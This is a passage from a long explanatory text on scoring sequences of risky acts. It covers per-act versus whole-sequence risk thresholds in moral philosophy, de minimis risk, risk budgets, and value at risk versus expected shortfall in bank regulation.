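A similar system for the three example sequences might give no points for discourtesies, 3 points for an act of severity 50 to 79, and an immediate ban for anything at 80 or above. With a limit of 12 points, the driver in A loses the licence at the collision, the driver in C loses it at the fourth broken arm, and the driver in B keeps it. Few people would object to those results, but the penalty still jumps between severity 79 and 80, so a single act at 80 brings a ban when three acts at 79 bring only 9 points.

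## Whether a risk limit applies to each act or to the whole sequence

Penalty points record offences that drivers have already committed, while a risk limit caps the chance of a grave event. Such a limit could apply to each act separately or to all of a person's acts together, and the same acts can pass one test and fail the other.

### Two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this as a problem for absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the benefits. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows for certain whether he means to kill them or doesn't realise the danger. In the first case, shooting him is defence of the innocent, but in the second it kills an innocent person, which such theories forbid.

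Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, sets out the three rules that Smith and Jackson considered. An absolutist could forbid every act that has any chance of being of the forbidden kind, which would rule out nearly everything, or only acts that are certain to be of that kind, which would rule out almost nothing. The third rule forbids acts whose chance of being of that kind exceeds a threshold somewhere in between.

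Suppose the threshold is 5% and the skier has a 5% chance of being innocent, so shooting him is permitted. On another slope, a second skier threatens ten other people and also has a 5% chance of being innocent, independently of the first. Shooting him is permitted too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, so shooting both is forbidden.

The contradiction depends on four premises:

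1. Killing an innocent person is wrong, however many lives it saves.
2. An act that may kill an innocent person is permitted if the chance is at most 5% and the benefit is large enough.
3. The 5% limit also applies to a pair of acts, through the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person.
4. If each of two acts is permitted whether or not the person does the other, then doing both is permitted.

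The skiers' innocence doesn't have to be independent, because the combined chance stays at 5% only if they are always innocent or guilty together.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls the last premise "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The words "whether or not" rule out cases such as a bomb-disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off by cutting both. She is permitted to cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone. The skiers aren't connected in this way, because shooting one doesn't change what the other intends or how many people are below him.

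An absolutist might hope to avoid thresholds by forbidding only intended harm, since people usually know what they intend. Huemer replies that someone can be sure of intending to harm a person and still not know whether that person is innocent. The absolutist then faces the same three options again.

Thresholds cause similar trouble for theories that require acts instead of forbidding them. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of modest help to the poor. Two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. The donor should give the money to the poor if each gift is judged separately, but should give the full $20,000 to the artists if the gifts are judged together.

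### A limit for each possible victim

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to each possible victim, rejecting the premise that it applies to a pair of acts. Lee-Stronach explains that their reply is meant for theories in which duties rest on the rights of individuals. On such theories, each skier has a right not to face more than a 5% risk of wrongful death, and shooting the other skier doesn't raise that risk. The pair has no rights of its own, so the combined 9.75% risk doesn't matter.

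The reply doesn't help when all the acts affect the same person. Suppose a patient needs three treatments, each with an independent 2% chance of harming her. Each treatment is within the limit, but the chance that at least one harms her is 5.9%. The doctor still has to know whether the limit applies to each treatment or to the whole course. Huemer grants that cases like this are rarer than cases in which the acts have different victims.

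In one example, a soldier in a just war can use any of three tactics to end the war and save many more lives than he takes. The limit is a 10% risk to any one innocent person.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, with a 10% chance that all are non-combatants and otherwise none | 10% | 50 |
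| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only shooting the brother breaks the limit. If the soldier had to choose between that and destroying a city, the limit would require him to destroy the city. The limit depends only on the highest risk to any one person, so like other peak measures, it ignores how many people are at risk.

A limit on expected deaths would rule out the bomb and the missile. The FAA's rules on latent failures combine two limits in this way, one for the fleet and one for the most dangerous flights. But this limit has to apply to some set of acts, so the absolutist would again have to say which acts belong together.

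### A limit for the whole sequence

Patrick Hawley's reply, also from 2008, applies the limit to the pair of acts. As Lee-Stronach describes it, the shooter first rules out any option that exceeds the threshold, then chooses among the rest, for instance by expected utility. The options are to shoot neither skier, one of them, or both. The risk of shooting both is over 5%, so the shooter should shoot one. On this view, shooting the second skier is permitted only if the shooter spares the first, so the acts don't meet the "whether or not" condition in the last premise. The drawback is that ten people die, although the case for saving them is as strong as the case for saving the other ten.

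Lee-Stronach objects that the rule can eliminate every option. In the example, a doctor has to give Drug A or Drug B to each of thirty patients with the same symptoms. Each patient has a 90% chance of responding to Drug A and otherwise responds to Drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. Drug A is clearly the better choice for every patient. But if everyone gets it, the chance that somebody is harmed is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%, so the rule eliminates this option even with a threshold as high as 95%. It also eliminates every other option, because giving even one patient Drug B raises the chance of harming somebody to about 99.5%.

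Huemer's main objection concerns policies that cover many acts. He uses criminal trials because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to punish the innocent, whereas many absolutists would permit shooting even an innocent skier who endangers others. Suppose the limit is again 5%, and courts follow an extremely cautious standard, convicting only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. If every conviction independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one wrongful conviction passes 5% at the 1,026th conviction. A large country could not run a criminal justice system under this limit.

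It is also unclear whose acts should count. If a jury must include the risks taken by all other juries, the standard of proof rises with every conviction in the country. If each juror counts only his or her own cases, the standard depends on who is on the jury. A juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence has room for a further risk of only about 1%, because

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)(1 - 0.0104) \approx 0.05$$

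That juror needs to be about 99% sure of guilt, while a juror with no earlier cases needs to be 95% sure. So two jurors on the same case could agree on all the evidence and still have to vote differently.

### Doing without a fixed threshold

Huemer concludes that it is better to give up the first premise, that killing an innocent person is wrong however many lives it saves. If the reason against an act that is certain to kill an innocent person has weight $W$, the reason against an act with probability $p$ of doing so has weight $p \times W$. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 100 people. At a 5% risk, the reason against shooting a skier is equivalent to five lives, and the shot saves ten. For two skiers, the reason against shooting both is equivalent to ten lives, and the shots save twenty. The verdict is the same whether the shots are judged separately or together,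 because the weights against shooting and the lives saved both add up across shots.

This seems the cleanest way to remove the contradiction, but enough cured headaches would again justify letting someone die.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, try to avoid that result while still using ordinary expected utility. They defend the view that one should always save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, which is a claim about the value of outcomes, not a ban on killing. In a model of this kind from Lee-Stronach's thesis, each further cured headache adds less value than the one before, so the total approaches a ceiling below the value of a life, a version of the cap Temkin proposed for hangnails. The model needs no threshold for risk, because a life still has a finite value and a small enough chance of saving one can be worth less than a certain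 cure for many headaches.

But the scorer still has to choose whether to evaluate each act separately or the whole sequence together. In Lee-Stronach's example, a donor can spend $1,000 on curing headaches, with a value of about 5, or on a 1% chance of saving a life, with an expected value of 0.1. The donor cures the headaches, then receives another $1,000. If the scorer includes the headaches already cured, curing more is worth only about 0.001, so the donor should spend the money on the chance of saving a life. Evaluated separately, the second donation is still worth about 5 if it goes to curing headaches.

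Starting again with every act absurdly implies that a donor who pays in monthly instalments does more good than one who pays the same sum at once, even though both cure the same headaches. Never starting again is no better, because the value of curing a headache today might then depend on every headache that anyone has ever cured. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the 2019 defence works only if there is a principled account of when to judge acts separately and when together.

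Lee-Stronach proves a general result about fixed thresholds in a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*. If a theory gives a verdict on every act, permits some risky acts and forbids others, and bases each prohibition only on the act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities, it can't always treat morally equivalent acts alike. Small permitted risks, repeated every week, can add up to the same overall risk as a single forbidden act. The result applies to limits on the probability of harm, on expected harm and on the variability of harm.

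Defenders of a fixed threshold could say that a sequence is never morally equivalent to a single act, but they would need to explain why. Lee-Stronach prefers theories in which the prohibition depends on what else the person could do. A rule could, for example, forbid any act with more expected wrongs than some alternative. Giving all thirty patients Drug A leads to three expected harms, compared with 27 for Drug B, so the rule permits Drug A for everyone. The rule works less well for the skiers, because not shooting has no chance of killing an innocent person. It therefore forbids any shooting unless letting ten people die also counts as a wrong.

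### Ignoring very small risks

People also avoid the problem by ignoring risks that are small enough. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives the example of driving to a shop for popcorn and chocolate, which carries some risk of killing an innocent person. Almost everyone accepts that risk, but if enough people make enough such trips, someone will certainly be killed.

The *de minimis* principle says that one may ignore a sufficiently small risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that it would let absolutist theories give usable guidance under risk, since people could ignore small chances of violating a duty. However, a cut-off for each act does not limit the number of acts. If the cut-off is a one in 10,000 chance of a grave event, and a company performs 10,000 independent acts just below it, the company may ignore the risk of each act, although the chance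 of at least one grave event is about 63%.

Applying a cut-off to each risk separately can lead people to ignore a certain death. Suppose the cut-off is one in 10,000, and a machine will kill exactly one of 10,001 people, chosen at random. Each person's risk is just below the cut-off, so someone who checks the names one by one will ignore all the risks. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a cut-off has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide, because either it requires them to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as a certain death, or people with ordinary knowledge and abilities can't use it.

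*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) restates the argument as a choice between applying the cut-off locally and applying it globally. If it applies locally, to one risk at a time, the verdict depends on how the risk is divided. Applying it globally, to all the risks together, avoids this problem, but then a driver can't ignore the risk of one trip without knowing about all the others and how they are connected. Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice. That is plausible when deciding which risks to investigate, because nobody can investigate everything, but it isn't a reason to leave known risks out of a total.

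Applying a strict cut-off also means ignoring small safety improvements that require no sacrifice. If two routes differ only in that one has a one in 20,000 chance of a rockfall, a driver who ignores that chance has no reason to choose the safer one.

Lee-Stronach defends a more careful version. The decision-maker should choose the cut-off that gives the best expected results when followed as a rule, given the stakes, the available time and the quality of the information. The decision-maker also ignores a possibility only if it is far less probable than the most likely alternative. For the machine, all 10,001 possible deaths are equally likely, so the decision-maker ignores none of them.

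Even so, it matters how someone lists the possibilities. If the list for one person has only two entries, "this person dies" and "someone else dies", the first is 10,000 times less likely than the second, so it is ignored. Lee-Stronach answers that the moral theory must first specify whether what matters is the risk to particular people or the chance that anyone dies. For this machine, the chance that anyone dies seems the right concern.

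### The harmless torturers

Small harms can be overlooked in the same way when the outcome is certain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each had one victim. Each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. The torturers then changed their method, and each pressed a button that turned the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffered just as much as before, but no torturer made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

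Parfit held that the torturers still act wrongly. Even if an act on its own harms nobody, it may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also thought that a pain could become worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer does harm a thousand people very slightly.

The two explanations lead to different ways of scoring. Suppose a victim's final pain has a severity of 80. If a scorer gives each turn of the switch a severity of 0.08, the thousand turns on one machine add up to 80. If the scorer instead gives 0 to any harm that nobody can notice, the total, mean and peak are all 0, and no single turn reaches a threshold. A scoring rule can't recover the harm from these zeros, so the scorer has to assess the turns as a set.

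Judging each torturer's whole record doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each torturer turns a thousand switches but only one for each victim. A limit on what one person may do to another would permit everything the thousand torturers do. It would forbid their acts only if it counted together what different people do to each victim. Counting different people's acts together is also what made the standard of proof rise from one jury to the next.

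### A risk budget

Organisations can deal with many small risks by setting a *risk budget*, a limit on the combined risk of a whole sequence of acts. Each act uses up part of the budget. Adding the probabilities is the simplest way to track how much has been used, and it never understates the combined risk. A budget of 5% for 1,000 deliveries allows an average risk of one in 20,000 per delivery.

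Under a risk budget, whether an act is allowed depends on the risk already taken. Suppose two drivers each have a yearly budget of 5% and are asked to make a delivery with a 1% risk. The driver who has used 4.5% must refuse, while the driver who has used 1% may go, although the delivery is equally dangerous to the public in both cases.

This is easy to justify for a budget of harm already done, since an injury remains after the act. But if the first driver's earlier deliveries all ended safely, they can no longer cause a collision, so counting them toward a risk limit may seem pointless.

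The argument for counting risks already taken is that the budget is meant to control a whole plan. Suppose a driver takes a 5% risk every day and starts a new budget after each safe day. The driver is within the limit every morning, but the chance of at least one collision in 100 days is 99.4%. By contrast, a plan whose total risk is within 5% at the start stays within the limit if the risks are independent, because the chance of a collision in the rest of the plan only falls as the driver completes deliveries safely.

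Some past risks also remain unresolved. A jury rarely learns whether the person it convicted was innocent, so the chance that it punished an innocent person remains after the trial. There is a better reason to include such a risk in the total than one whose outcome is known.

A limit on the chance of at least one grave event stops being useful once such an event has happened, because the chance is then 100% and no further act can raise it. A rule that forbids every act while the chance is above 5% would stop a driver from ever working again, and a rule that forbids only acts that increase the chance would let the driver do anything. A limit on the expected number of grave events avoids both results, because every risky act still adds to that number.

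Someone also has to decide where the sequence begins and ends. The table shows the chance of at least one grave event over twenty years if people use all of a 5% risk budget each time and the risks are independent.

| The 5% budget covers | Chance over twenty years |
|---|---|
| Each month | More than 99.99% |
| Each year | 64% |
| Each decade | 9.75% |
| The whole twenty years | 5% |

Anyone who can choose the boundaries can therefore make the limit almost meaningless. A manager might call each week's deliveries a new project, much as a depositor splits cash to stay below a reporting limit. Dividing the work between people has a similar effect. If each of ten drivers uses up a separate 5% budget, the chance of at least one collision among them is about 40%. The depot can prevent this by dividing one budget among all its drivers. This is much harder for people with no common manager, such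 as Huemer's jurors.

Resetting the risk budget on a fixed date leaves a smaller gap. A driver can use one year's budget on 31 December and the next on 1 January, taking a combined risk of 9.75% in two days. Applying the limit to any twelve-month period closes that gap, just as penalty points are counted over a rolling three years. The total risk still grows over decades.

A budget that never resets caps the total risk, but it eventually leaves almost no room to act. A depot with a total budget of 5% could allow itself half of what remains each year, starting with 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. In the tenth year, its allowance would be about one in 20,000. Unless deliveries became far safer, the depot would have to stop making them.

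A risk budget for work that continues indefinitely therefore has to be reset from time to time, and the person whose acts use it up shouldn't control when. A regulator or insurer can fix the period before anyone knows how the acts will turn out, and can refuse to start a new one early if the only reason is that the last few acts were safe. Whoever sets the budget also has to decide whether it changes with the amount of work. If a depot doubles its deliveries under a fixed budget, it has to halve the average risk of each one. If the budget grows in proportion to the deliveries, it limits the average risk per delivery but not the total.

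## Value at risk and expected shortfall

A risk budget limits how likely a grave event is, but not how much harm it does. The depot's chance limit had the same gap, which is why the motorway passed it. Banks have the same problem with trading losses, and two financial measures, value at risk and expected shortfall, deal with it differently.

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a bank exceeds with only a stated small probability. If $L$ is the uncertain loss and $\beta$ is a confidence level such as 95%, then

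$$\text{VaR}_\beta(L) = \min\{v : P(L \le v) \ge \beta\}$$

A chance limit is therefore a limit on VaR. For example, requiring that total harm exceed 10 with a probability of at most 5% is the same as requiring that the 95% VaR be at most 10. *Expected shortfall* (ES), also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst $1-\beta$ of cases, or the worst 5% when $\beta$ is 95%.

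| Route | Possible total harm | Expected total | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | Always 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Country road | 90 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| Motorway | 600 with probability 0.02, otherwise 0 | 12 | 0 | 240 |

The motorway is the safest route by VaR but by far the most dangerous by ES. If the harm on the motorway were 6,000 instead of 600, its VaR would still be 0, but its ES would rise to 2,400.

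### Which cases count as the worst 5%

A common shortcut defines ES as the average of the losses beyond VaR. This works when losses vary continuously, so that no single amount has a positive probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, show that it can fail when some amount does. With harm, zero is usually such an amount, because many possible futures contain no harm.

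On the motorway, VaR is 0. The average of all losses above 0 is 600, and the average of all losses at or above 0 is 12, which is just the expected harm. Neither is the average of the worst 5% of cases, which consist of the 2% with harm of 600 and another 3% with none. Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition takes only as many of the cases at VaR as it needs to fill the tail:

$$\text{ES}_\beta = \lambda\,\text{VaR}_\beta + (1-\lambda)\,E[L \mid L > \text{VaR}_\beta], \qquad \lambda = \frac{P(L \le \text{VaR}_\beta) - \beta}{1-\beta}$$

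Here $\lambda$ is the share of the tail that lies exactly at VaR. For the motorway, $\lambda$ is (0.98 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.6, so ES is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 600 = 240. If VaR is the largest possible loss, ES equals VaR.

### Two bonds

The standard example against VaR uses two bonds from different companies. Each bond loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing, and the two companies fail independently. The last column is for an investor who buys two bonds from the same company.

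| | One bond | One bond from each company | Two bonds from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 0 | 96% | 92.16% | 96% |
| Chance of losing 100 | 4% | 7.68% | – |
| Chance of losing 200 | – | 0.16% | 4% |
| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 95% ES | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

Each bond has a VaR of 0 because its chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance of a loss on at least one bond is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100, even though the separate VaRs add up to 0. ES is 80 for each bond and 103.2 for the pair, which is well below the sum of 160.

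The skiers example had the same problem, since two acts were each within a 5% limit but together exceeded it. Any threshold on probability counts the risks below it as zero, even though enough of them can add up to a risk above it. Suppose a bank has twenty trading desks, each with one such bond from a different company. Every desk reports a VaR of 0, but the bank has a 56% chance of at least one loss, and its own VaR is 200.

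The investor who buys both bonds from one company also has the lower VaR, 0 against 100, while the investor who spreads the money has the lower ES. For money, ES is the better guide here, since the expected loss is the same either way and the larger loss is far more likely without spreading. For injuries, the better measure is less obvious, because someone who wants above all to avoid any injury would prefer a 4% chance of two injuries to a 7.84% chance of at least one.

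### Between the average and the worst case

The share of cases in the tail determines where ES falls between the mean and the worst case. For one bond from each company, the results are:

| Share of worst cases | ES | VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | – |
| 50% | 16 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 | 0 |
| 5% | 103.2 | 100 |
| 1% | 116 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 200 |

When the share includes all cases, ES equals the expected loss. As the share shrinks, ES rises towards the worst possible loss, and with a finite list of possible losses, it reaches that loss. In this example, that happens at a share of 0.16%, the chance that both companies fail.

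ES changes gradually with the share, but VaR jumps from 0 to 100 when the share drops below 7.84%. Rockafellar and Uryasev regard such jumps as a serious fault in a measure that determines how banks handle enormous sums. For the two bonds, a depot that chose a 10% tail would calculate a VaR of 0 and one that chose 7% would calculate 100, though it's hard to think of a reason to prefer either percentage.

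ES averages losses within the tail, so a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 500 both have a 95% ES of 100. A scorer who considers the second much worse needs to average over a smaller share of the worst outcomes, or use a measure that gives more weight to worse losses within the tail.

### Four properties of a coherent measure

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it has all of them. If $\rho(L)$ is the risk of an uncertain loss $L$, the properties are:

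1. Monotonicity: if $L_1 \le L_2$ in every possible outcome, then $\rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$. A position that never loses more than another is no riskier.
2. Subadditivity: $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$. Combining two positions creates no extra risk.
3. Positive homogeneity: $\rho(cL) = c\,\rho(L)$ for any $c > 0$. Doubling a position doubles its risk.
4. Translation invariance: $\rho(L + k) = \rho(L) + k$ for any fixed amount $k$. A certain extra loss of 5 raises the risk by 5.

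ES has all four properties. VaR lacks only subadditivity, as the two bonds show. The shortcut definitions of ES aren't subadditive either. For example, the average of losses at or above VaR is 4 for each bond but about 102 for the pair.

Expected loss and worst possible loss are coherent too, so coherence alone isn't a reason to choose expected shortfall. Anyone choosing among the three still has to decide how much the rare cases matter.

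For harm, subadditivity is the most useful of the four. It lets a manager divide one limit among several people without knowing how their risks are connected. If ten drivers each keep the ES of their total harm at or below 10, the depot's ES can't exceed 100, whether their collisions are independent or all happen on the same icy morning. Limits on each driver's VaR give no such guarantee. The bound can be very loose, though. The twenty desks' ES figures add up to 1,600, while the bank's own ES is about 305.

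The property concerns the sum of two losses. When the harms don't add, as with the vans that block both of a hospital's ambulance exits, the property doesn't help, and no choice of $\rho$ corrects for that.

The other properties are easier to question. Positive homogeneity is doubtful even in finance, because a bank may struggle to sell a very large holding without driving down the price, so doubling the holding may more than double the risk. Some theorists therefore replace homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker condition, convexity, under which the risk of a mixture of two positions is never greater than the corresponding weighted average of their risks. Translation invariance lets us read $\rho$ as an amount of capital, since each pound of cash that a bank sets aside lowers its risk by one pound. A depot has less use for this property, because it has no equivalent reserve to set against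 injuries.

One advantage of VaR for harm scores is that it needs only an ordinal scale, because it picks out a position in the ordered list of outcomes. ES averages severities, so it needs a scale with at least equal intervals. A scorer who can only roughly rank severities can say that only one shift in twenty is worse than "serious", but can't meaningfully average the shifts beyond that point.

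### Expected shortfall as the cheapest reserve

The definition of ES starts from VaR, which is awkward to calculate and harder to minimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this step:

$$\text{ES}_\beta(L) = \min_a \left\{ a + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,E[\max(L - a,\, 0)] \right\}$$

We can read the formula as the problem of choosing a reserve. A bank sets aside an amount $a$ in advance. If the loss exceeds $a$, the bank must find the rest at short notice, and each missing pound costs it $1/(1-\beta)$ pounds, which is 20 at the 95% level. A larger reserve reduces these expensive gaps but ties up more money that the bank will rarely need. VaR is the reserve with the lowest expected cost, and ES is that expected cost.

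For the pair of bonds, a reserve of 0 costs 20 × 8 = 160. A reserve of 100 leaves a gap of 100 with probability 0.0016, so it costs 100 + 20 × 0.16 = 103.2. A reserve of 200 leaves no gap and costs 200. The minimum is 103.2, as before.

The formula matters most when someone has to choose among many plans. A planner can simulate $q$ possible futures and replace the expectation with an average:

$$a + \frac{1}{q(1-\beta)} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \max(L_k - a,\, 0)$$

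The planner then minimises this over $a$ and the available plans together. If the loss in each future is a linear function of the plan, as it is for a portfolio of shares, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of simulated futures. VaR from simulated futures can have many local minima, so a search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

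Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that minimising VaR, ES or the variance leads to the same portfolio if losses follow a normal distribution and the investor's required return is a binding constraint. They used this case to check their method on a mix of government bonds and shares in large and small American companies. Collisions don't follow a normal distribution, so the choice of measure may matter for a depot.

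### How an investor responds to a VaR limit

The motorway example shows that a plan can pass a VaR limit and still be very dangerous. More worryingly, the limit may push people towards such plans. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied this in a model of an investor who maximises expected utility from wealth at a fixed future date. The limit allows wealth on that date to fall below a floor with probability at most $\alpha$.

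The investor can buy protection against any particular state of the economy, but protection costs the most for the worst states, when money is scarce. The VaR limit counts every shortfall the same, whatever its size. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to divide the future into three parts:

- In good states, the investor follows much the same strategy as someone with no limit.
- In moderately bad states, the investor pays for enough protection to keep wealth exactly at the floor.
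- In the worst states, which have a combined probability of exactly $\alpha$, the investor buys no protection at all.

The limit makes losses less frequent but the largest losses larger, because the investor pays for the protection in the middle states with wealth from the other states, including the worst ones. In one of Basak and Shapiro's numerical cases, the horizon is a year, the floor is 90% of starting wealth and $\alpha$ is 1%. Their formulas imply that wealth drops abruptly from 90% to about 40% at the edge of the worst states, where an investor with no limit would have about 45%.

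A value-at-risk limit can also encourage an investor to gamble. When the economy nears the worst states before the final date, the investor puts more into shares than someone with no limit would, hoping to get back above the floor.

Basak and Shapiro compared the VaR limit with a limit on the expected size of the shortfall, in present value. An investor under the shortfall limit partly insures against the worst states and ends up with more in them than an investor with no limit. In many of the cases they calculated, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the shortfall limit. Most of that difference comes from the protection the shortfall limit provides, since the VaR limit made those losses only 1% to 10% larger than they were with no limit.

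The result also rests on the strong assumptions that the investor can trade continuously, insure against every state and calculate every probability correctly, and that the limit applies on only one date. Basak and Shapiro report that many of the results hold qualitatively when the limit applies repeatedly. But Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that adding sudden price jumps moves the investor towards insuring all states, which reduces the problem.

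The effect on the wider market is less clear. In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with VaR limits make share prices more volatile when the market is falling and less volatile when it is rising. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intended, but in some cases raise the probability of extreme losses.

The incentive doesn't depend on the details of financial markets. If a depot manager must keep the chance of a serious collision below 5%, the rule gives the manager no reason to spend money on making such a collision less severe. An expected shortfall limit would, because every reduction in severity within the tail lowers the score.

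### The change in bank regulation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards that national regulators write into law. From the 1990s, it allowed banks to use their own models, based on 99% VaR, to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, it proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% ES, mainly because VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it may be. It adopted the change in 2016 and revised the standard in 2019.

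The new standard is at least as strict as the old one, despite its lower percentage. For normally distributed losses with an average of zero, 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% ES is 2.34, so a bank would need almost the same capital under either. ES exceeds VaR by more when extreme losses are more common. It is about 11% higher under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model for heavy-tailed losses.

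Adoption has been slow. The European Union wrote the new rules into law, but in 2025 the European Commission postponed their use for capital requirements to January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority chose the same date for most of its new capital rules, but in 2025 it proposed delaying the part on banks' own trading models, which covers ES, until January 2028. American regulators proposed the change in 2023 as part of a wider package of capital rules, which banks strongly opposed, and had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

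### Checking the forecasts afterwards

Regulators need to check a bank's risk forecasts against its actual losses, which they call back-testing. Back-testing VaR is simple. A bank that reports 99% VaR each day should lose more than the reported amount on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. If it has ten such days, the model is probably wrong.

ES is harder to check than VaR, partly because it depends on few days. At the 97.5% level, only about six trading days a year fall in the tail, and a single extreme loss can dominate the average.

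There is also a theoretical objection to ES. To compare two forecasters fairly, a regulator would like a penalty that is lowest on average for someone who reports the true figure. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) showed that no such penalty exists for ES. For the mean, the regulator can use the squared error. For 95% VaR, the regulator can assign 19 points for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and one point for each unit by which the loss falls below it.

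A small example shows why. On one type of day, a bank always loses 50. On another, it loses 100 with probability 2.5% and otherwise nothing. The 95% ES is 50 on both types of day. Now suppose the bank doesn't know which type tomorrow will be, and each is equally likely. It will lose 100 with probability 1.25% and 50 with probability 50%, so its ES is

$$\frac{0.0125 \times 100 + 0.0375 \times 50}{0.05} = 62.5$$

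A penalty that worked for ES would be lowest at a forecast of 50 on both types of day. Its average over the two would then also be lowest at 50, so the bank would do best by reporting 50 when the true figure is 62.5.

Fissler and Ziegel replied in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2016) that a suitable penalty exists if the bank reports VaR and ES together. The example does not rule out such a penalty, because its two types of day have different VaRs, 50 and 0. If two types of day have the same VaR and the same ES, a mixture of them does too. This follows from the reserve formula, because once VaR fixes the reserve, ES is an expected cost, which can be averaged across types of day.

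This answers the theoretical objection, since a bank that calculates ES can also report VaR, but it doesn't add more days to the tail. The Basel standard uses ES to set capital but still back-tests banks' models with VaR. A depot with one serious collision every few years can't check either measure closely from its own records, so the manager would have to pool data from many depots.

### Tail averages over the acts in a record

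A scorer can borrow the idea of ES for a finished record by averaging the most severe acts in it. Acerbi (2002), in *Spectral measures of risk*, supplies a general form for this. Sort the severities from highest to lowest, $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge x_{(n)}$, and calculate

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

With equal weights the score is the mean, and with all the weight on $x_{(1)}$ it is the peak. Equal weights on only the worst few acts give a tail average, and gradually falling weights give a smoother rule. Because the weights are never negative and depend only on rank, making an act worse can never lower the score. The earlier rule lacked that guarantee because its weights changed with the severities. Power means also lie between the mean and the peak, but they transform the severities instead of weighting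 them by rank.

Acerbi shows that measures of this kind are coherent for any fixed number of values. But the length of a record isn't fixed, and a driver can change it by adding harmless acts. As with A earlier, this can lower an average over a share of the acts, but not one over a set number:

| Sequence | Worst 5% of acts | Worst 5% after 800 harmless acts | Worst ten acts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
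| A | 9.9 | 2.78 | 9.9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 12.8 | 60 |

For a single act of severity $S$ among $n$ harmless ones, the mean is roughly $S/n$ and, once the record is longer than 20 acts, the average of the worst 5% is roughly $20S/n$. Both shrink at the same rate as harmless acts are added. B's tail average stays the same only because its acts all have the same severity and there are enough of them to fill the larger tail of fifty acts.

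The same arithmetic causes no problem in ES because the cases there are alternatives. Only one of the possible futures will happen, so making a harmless one more likely makes the others less likely and lowers the risk. But the acts in a record all happened, so a harmless delivery in the afternoon does not reduce the harm from a collision that morning.

Averaging the worst share of the acts makes sense when the record is used to predict the next act. If a driver's past deliveries are independent samples of the same habits, the average severity of the worst 5% estimates the expected shortfall of the next delivery's severity, and a thousand safe deliveries are good evidence that the next one will be safe. The estimate is poor if conditions have changed or if the driver added easy deliveries to improve the figure.

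A scorer who wants the tail risk of a whole plan should combine the acts within each possible future, then average over the worst futures. Harmless deliveries add nothing to the total in any future, so they leave the ES of the total unchanged. The result still depends on how the acts in each future are combined. Suppose the depot manager expects a shift like B with probability 0.9 and one like A with probability 0.1. If each shift is scored by its total harm, the worst 5% of shifts are all like B and the 95% ES is 400. Scoring by peak harm gives an ES of 90, because the worst 5% are then all like A. The manager therefore has to specify what a shift's score measures before the ES can be interpreted.

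## Losses along the way: drawdown and risk over time

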